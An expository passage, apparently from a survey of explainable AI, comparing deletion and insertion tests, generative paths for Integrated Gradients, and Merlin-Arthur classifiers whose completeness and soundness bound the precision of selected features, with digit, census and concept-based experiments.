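A network can also learn to handle missing pixels from the start. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes ViaSHAP, which trains a classifier on partly hidden inputs and makes each prediction a sum of estimated Shapley values. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, ViaSHAP's explanations scored better than FastSHAP's in tests that removed or added pixels in order of importance. ViaSHAP can't explain a classifier that has already been trained.

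### Scoring explanations by deletion and insertion

Tests that hide or reveal pixels are the most common way to compare explanations of image classifiers. A deletion test hides the pixels one group at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and averages the probability of the original class along the way. A low score indicates a good explanation, because the probability fell quickly. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals pixels in the same order, so a high score is better.

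Both tests hide pixels, usually with the same off-distribution fills that the explanations use. A score therefore depends partly on how the classifier reacts to grey patches or to holes of a certain shape. An explanation can score well simply because it uses the same fill as the test.

Covert and colleagues used their fine-tuned network instead. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, their estimated Shapley values had a deletion score of 0.691 (lower is better), compared with 0.951 for a random order and 0.937 for GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method. On X-rays, the scores were 0.307 for the Shapley values, 0.847 for a random order and 0.681 for GradCAM. The fine-tuned network was used both to estimate the Shapley values and to calculate these scores, which favours the Shapley values, but they also had the best scores when a separately trained network was used for scoring.

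Shapley values lost their lead when Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images with each method's top-ranked patches removed. Accuracy now fell faster with several other methods. This is probably because removing the patches with the highest Shapley values cut out the object so neatly that the retrained network could recognise it from the shape and position of the hole. When the researchers withheld the patches' positions from the network, Shapley values led again, at least when few patches were missing.

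*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a deletion test that fills the hidden patches by inpainting. The generator is set up to change the image into one of the classifier's second-choice class, and a good explanation should identify the patches that make this possible. If the test hides more than half of the image, the generator often just adds another object, so the test stops at 50%. The inpainted images look more natural than images with grey patches, but they are not samples from D given x_S, because the inpainting is directed towards a particular class.

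### Do realistic paths improve integrated gradients?

Integrated Gradients also uses unrealistic images. It averages the classifier's slope along a path, usually a straight line from a black baseline image to x. The images along this line are darkened versions of x, so several research groups have replaced it with a curved path through images from a generative model. These methods run the generator backwards from x to find a matching noise image, then follow the generator's path from the noise to x.

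In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) point out that this changes both the baseline and the path, and they tested the two changes separately. They used three photograph collections, two classifiers and two generators. The generators were a diffusion model and a flow-matching model, which tends to follow straighter paths. For each generator, they made 48 statistical comparisons across nine metrics.

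Straightening the path between the same two images improved the diffusion results in 33 of the 48 comparisons and worsened them in three. For the flow-matching model, it improved 10 and worsened 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. Generative paths therefore brought no consistent benefit. Using each photograph's own noise image as its baseline didn't help either. When Kavak and Wachinger gave each photograph a noise image made for another, the deletion score improved in all 12 combinations of collection, classifier and generator.

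They then dropped the generator and used a straight line from a single random Gaussian image. This simpler path did better than the full generative methods in 63 of 96 comparisons and worse in five. Averaging over 16 such random baselines did better still, ranking first of 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two. However, the average takes 16 times as many gradient calculations as a single path, and the comparison didn't include a generative method averaged over 16 paths. The single random baseline uses the same number of steps as a generative path, so its result is fairer evidence that the generator is unnecessary.

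The study doesn't test conditional inpainting for Shapley values. Inpainting keeps x_S fixed and fills in the other pixels, whereas the study's paths change every pixel at once and never sample from D given x_S. A generator that doesn't help with these paths could still help with inpainting.

Five of the nine metrics, including deletion and insertion, also replace hidden pixels with the average colour of the training images. The resulting images have large areas of uniform colour, which D would almost never produce, although Kavak and Wachinger say that this common practice avoids off-distribution artefacts. These five metrics measure how well explanations predict the classifier's response to such images, and the explanations could rank differently with realistic completions.

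## Can a feature's importance be guaranteed without the conditional distribution?

We can't check the precision of a set of pixels directly because almost no other photograph has the same values at those pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues instead build a classifier that decides from a small part of each input and comes with a lower bound on the average precision of those parts. The bound uses error rates that we can measure on ordinary test images, so we don't have to model D given x_S.

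The idea comes from complexity theory, where Merlin-Arthur protocols describe how to check a proof from someone untrustworthy. Merlin has unlimited computing power and supplies the proof, and Arthur, who has much less, checks it. The Merlin-Arthur classifier consists of three programs:

- Merlin receives an input x and its true class c(x), picks a limited number of features S, and sends their values x_S to Arthur. Its aim is for Arthur to give the right class.
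- Morgana does the same, but aims for the wrong class.
- Arthur receives x_S without knowing who sent it, and answers with one of the two classes or "don't know".

We will call x_S the message.

### Sea and sky

Suppose half of our photographs show boats, half show islands, and all contain the same sea and sky, so neither sea nor sky is evidence for either class. If Merlin and Arthur train without Morgana, Merlin can still learn to send the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. His choice then signals the class, as in L2X, and Arthur will always be right. Turan, in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*, puts the probability of "boat" given the sea at 0.5 among the original photographs and 1 among Merlin's messages.

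Morgana can exploit this code by sending the sky from a photograph of a boat, which makes Arthur answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to learn to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then needs messages that Morgana can't find in the other class, so he has to send the boat or the island itself.

Arthur judges each message alone, whereas in debate, a related proposal from AI safety research, the judge sees both sides' arguments together. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which judging the messages together would let uninformative ones through. Each input is a pair of neighbouring whole numbers, odd first and even second, and the class depends on which is larger. A 3 could come from (3,2) or (3,4), so by itself it doesn't reveal the class. But if Merlin always reveals the smaller number, Arthur can infer that the other is larger and classify correctly, whatever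 Morgana adds. If Arthur saw Morgana's message alone, Morgana could fool him by revealing the larger number.

### Two error rates

Completeness is the probability that Arthur gives the right class in response to Merlin's message. Soundness is the probability that Arthur does not give the wrong class in response to Morgana's message, so "don't know" counts as a success. We measure both separately for each class and use the worse result. The completeness error ε_c is 1 minus completeness, and the soundness error ε_s is 1 minus soundness.

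To measure completeness, we run Merlin on each test image, pass the message to Arthur and compare Arthur's answer with the label. We measure soundness the same way, with Morgana in place of Merlin. Each image gives a yes-or-no result on its own, whereas measuring precision would require a second image with the same pixels. With 10,000 test images per class, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that none of the four true error rates (two per class) is more than 0.015 above its measured value.

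We need both rates, because Arthur would be perfectly sound if he always answered "don't know", and the sea-and-sky code is perfectly complete. When messages are short, Arthur may be unable to do well on both. For example, if the three-bit classifier's output is the true class and Merlin can reveal only one bit, X1 = 0 or X2 = 0 proves class 0, but no single bit proves class 1. If Arthur accepts X1 = 1 as evidence for class 1, Morgana can fool him on the third of class-0 inputs that have X1 = 1 and X2 = 0. If he accepts no single bit as evidence for class 1, completeness for that class is zero. With two bits per message, both errors can be zero.

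### The bound

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) ε_s / [ 1 − ε_c + (κ/α) ε_s / B ].

The average precision here is that of Merlin's messages, measured for the true class. The other symbols are:

- B, the class imbalance, is the frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one.
- α, Morgana's relative success rate, compares Morgana's ability to find convincing messages with Merlin's.
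- κ (kappa), the asymmetric feature correlation, measures how differently messages cluster in the two classes.

If both errors are 0.05 and the other constants are 1, the bound is 0.90. At least 95% of boat photographs contain a message that Merlin uses to convince Arthur that a photograph shows a boat. At most 5% of island photographs contain such a message, because a perfect Morgana would find it and fool Arthur. If the classes are equally common, a photograph that contains one of these messages therefore shows a boat with probability at least 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. The messages for the 5% of photographs on which Merlin fails might have zero precision, so we subtract another 0.05 to get 0.90.

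This argument shows that finding any one of the messages is good evidence for a boat, but not that each message is good evidence by itself. κ corrects for the difference. With κ = 6, the bound falls to 0.71. Converted to information, the two precision bounds guarantee averages of 0.53 and 0.13 bits about the class, out of a possible 1 bit. Class imbalance matters much less. If one class is nine times as common as the other and κ = 1, the bound is still 0.898.

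### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate κ with a dataset of 14 images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the second class, six images each show one of those fruits, and a seventh shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever possible, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This fails only on the two images that show six objects, so both errors are 1/7. Yet each fish appears in one image of each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

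We can calculate κ using the set of all six fish. Among images of the second class that contain any fish, the probability of finding a particular fish is 1, because the only such image contains all six. Among such images of the first class, it is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. In general, we take the largest such ratio for the messages in each image, average over the images of one class that contain any message from the set, and choose the set and class that give the highest average.

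With κ = 6, the bound for this dataset is 0.36, which is consistent with the true average precision of 0.5. Wrongly assuming κ = 1 would give a false guarantee of 0.71. The problem gets worse with more fish and fruits. With 99 of each, both errors would be only 1%, but the messages would still be uninformative.

A second theorem avoids κ by leaving some inputs out. Suppose Morgana plays perfectly and, on a share ε of inputs, either Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds. Then Merlin's messages have precision 1 within some set that contains at least 1 − ε of the inputs. Here, that set is the 12 images with a single fish or fruit. A perfect Morgana is realistic for small tables, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14.

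For photographs we don't know κ, but it can't exceed the number of possible messages in one input. If Merlin sends one of 196 patches, κ is at most 196. With errors of 0.05, this worst case reduces the bound to 0.04. To get back to 0.90, we would need a soundness error of about 0.00026, and to be confident of that we would need about 12,000 test images of each class with no failures. If Merlin can send any ten patches, each photograph contains over 10^16 possible messages, so this limit on κ is useless.

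### How strong must Morgana be?

The proof allows for an imperfect Morgana, whose success relative to Merlin's is measured by α. To calculate α for a given class, we consider only inputs that contain one of the messages Merlin uses to convince Arthur of that class. We divide Morgana's success rate at convincing Arthur of that class on inputs from the other class by Merlin's success rate on inputs from the class itself. We do this for both classes and use the smaller ratio. The bound depends on κ and α only through κ/α, so a Morgana with one sixth of Merlin's success rate weakens it as much as κ = 6 does.

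Wäldchen and colleagues argue that α should be large in practice if Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They also construct an exception in which each image in the first class has k nonzero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number s. For each of these images, the second class has an image that contains the same k pixels among many other nonzero ones. Merlin sends the k pixels for the first class and any k + 1 nonzero pixels for the second, and Arthur checks the sum or counts the pixels.

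Arthur is always right, although the k pixels occur equally often in both classes. Morgana could exploit this only by finding k pixels that add up to s in an image with many nonzero pixels, which is a version of the NP-hard subset-sum problem. Merlin can find his k pixels easily because images in the first class have no other nonzero pixels. The measured soundness could therefore look excellent merely because Morgana's search is harder than Merlin's.

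### Tests on digits and census data

In the experiments, Arthur is a neural network that trains on messages from both Merlin and Morgana, with the hidden features set to a fixed or random value. A parameter γ sets the weight of Morgana's messages. Merlin and Morgana are either networks or optimisers that search for the best message for each input separately.

Wäldchen and colleagues first tested the bound on pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, where small groups of pixels recur often enough to estimate precision. The bound stayed below the estimated average precision throughout. It was tight for masks with many pixels but dropped sharply for very small ones. One reason is that Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two digits when masks were small, and the bound uses the result for the worse class. The bound was also pessimistic when Merlin was a network and Morgana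 an optimiser, because only Morgana could adapt to the test images.

They take these results as evidence that κ and α are moderate for these digits. This evidence is limited because a loose bound could stay below the true precision even with a large κ, and the estimates are sometimes based on little more than a dozen matching images.

Morgana's effect is clearer in a comparison on the digits 1 to 5. Without Morgana, the classification error stayed low as the masks shrank, even though the selected pixels contained less and less information about the digit. With Morgana and a soundness error below 5%, the signalling disappeared and small masks led to more errors.

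The census experiment tests whether a classifier can hide its reliance on a protected attribute. Wäldchen and colleagues trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier to accept men and reject women. Each message contained one column of the data, and they penalized Merlin for sending the "sex" column. Some runs required soundness of at least 90%.

| Soundness required? | Penalty for sending "sex" | What Merlin sent | Result |
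|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Sex | Discrimination, visible |
| No | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Discrimination, hidden |
| Yes | 3.5 | Sex | Discrimination, visible |
| Yes | 10 | Other columns | Completeness of 45%, close to chance |

When soundness was required, Merlin could either discriminate or hide the reason, but not both. Wäldchen and colleagues found that ordinary networks could do both. They trained networks for the same task, one for each of six attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, with a penalty on the importance score for "sex". The networks reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network without the "sex" column, but none of the six methods highlighted "sex" strongly.

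The main test left out the marital status and relationship columns. With them restored, Merlin hid "sex" and still reached a completeness of 71%, mostly by sending "relationship". This is consistent with the theorem, because the relationship column is informative about sex. The guarantee makes the proxy visible, but people still have to decide whether using it is discrimination.

### Is a large kappa hard to exploit?

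Even if a dataset has a large κ, Merlin and Arthur still have to find messages that exploit it. Wäldchen considered a pair that tries to deceive an auditor by using the least precise messages that keep both errors below given limits. He proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find these messages unless P = NP.

The proof uses the problem of choosing k points in a network so that as many lines as possible run between them. Each point becomes an input outside the class, and each line becomes two inputs inside the class, which share two possible messages. One message occurs only in those two inputs, so its precision is 1. The other also occurs in the two outside inputs for the line's endpoints, so its precision is 0.5.

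The deceivers want to use the imprecise messages as often as possible, but each one lets Morgana fool Arthur on two outside inputs. If the soundness limit allows k such inputs, the deceivers do best by choosing the k points with the most lines between them.

Approximating the best deception is also hard. If a further conjecture about finding dense groups of points holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly m^(1/8), where m is the number of possible messages. For 10^16 messages, this factor is about 100.

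Wäldchen cautions that this doesn't rule out deception. The result concerns the worst case, and classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet neural networks classify real data successfully. The argument has a gap even in the worst case. The greatest possible imprecision can be about m times what the measured errors suggest, so falling short of it by a factor of m^(1/8) still leaves plenty of room for deception. Deception is also harder because a code learned on training images must work on test images, which should exclude codes based on accidental details of the training set.

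### From pixels to concepts

Turan trained a Merlin-Arthur classifier to detect the digit 1 in photographs of house numbers. In preliminary results, the selected pixels were mostly where the digit was. But Turan names unstable training as an open problem, since Merlin and Morgana have opposing effects on Arthur.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla et al., 2026) makes the task easier by replacing pixels with concepts. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a pretrained model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, to score each image against 10,000 common words and phrases from image captions. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores to send to Arthur. For photographs of cowboy hats, Merlin often chose the scores for "fedora", "cowgirl" and "rodeo". Merlin doesn't receive the true class in this version, so completeness is the same as ordinary accuracy.

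The table compares this method with an ordinary image network and with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that uses pixels. COCOLogic contains photographs classified by logical rules about their contents, and CLEVR-Hans7 contains computer-generated images of simple objects. For CLEVR-Hans7, the method uses a different concept model and 12 concepts per message.

| Dataset | Ordinary network: accuracy | Pixel messages: completeness | Concept messages: completeness | Concept messages: soundness |
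|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 100% |

Concepts clearly work better than pixels on real photographs, but CLIP partly explains the favorable comparison with ordinary networks. A classifier that used all 10,000 CLIP scores reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic. Restricting Arthur to 32 concepts and training against Morgana therefore reduced these figures by about 3, 10 and 6 percentage points.

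Morgana was essential for soundness. When Turan and colleagues gave Morgana's messages no weight in training, soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet, while completeness stayed high.

These soundness figures do not guarantee precision. Turan and colleagues could not estimate κ or α, so they did not compute the bound. They also could not check precision directly, since two photographs almost never have exactly the same CLIP scores.

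The theorem also covers only two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to one class against all the others. For ImageNet, with 1,000 equally common classes, this gives an average precision of 99.8% before we know any features, because two random photographs are nearly always both outside the chosen class. But the bound can't exceed completeness, which averages 67%, so even with perfect soundness and κ = 1 it would be uninformative for a typical ImageNet class.

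*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the protocol to language models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Merlin provides helpful evidence, and Morgana provides misleading context. The language model plays Arthur and is trained without information about where the context came from.

### Biased data and audits

The measured errors describe the distribution that the test images come from. If every photograph of water in the test set also contains a ship, Arthur can accept water as evidence for "ship" without losing soundness, because no image from the other class contains water for Morgana to send. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for this case. It lowers a message's guaranteed precision in the real world by the amount that the dataset misrepresents the message's link to the class. A message such as water for "ship" can therefore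 point to a bias in the data, but someone has to notice that it is surprising.

Morgana can expose a shortcut only if the data contain exceptions to it, and experiments with the concept version are consistent with this. Turan and colleagues trained it on computer-generated images in which a shortcut, such as the colour of a cube, predicted the class, and tested it on images without the shortcut. With three classes and no shortcut-free training images, it reached 94.2% accuracy, slightly below the 95.0% of a network that used the same concepts without Merlin and Morgana. With 105 shortcut-free training images, it reached 97.1%, compared with 94.8% for the other network.

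Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. The company's past decisions would serve as the true classes, and an auditor would measure soundness with their own Morgana. The auditor could then inspect Merlin's messages for protected attributes and their proxies. The audit depends on the auditor's search being about as powerful as the company's, because a weak Morgana would make Arthur's soundness look higher than it is.

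The company would also have to use the Merlin-Arthur classifier for its actual decisions. *Interactive Classification 2* explains that the approach is to design a classifier that is interpretable from the start, so the bound doesn't apply to a network that a bank or hospital already uses. The bound also guarantees little to any one applicant, because with an average precision of 0.90, Markov's inequality guarantees a precision of at least 0.8 for only half of the inputs.
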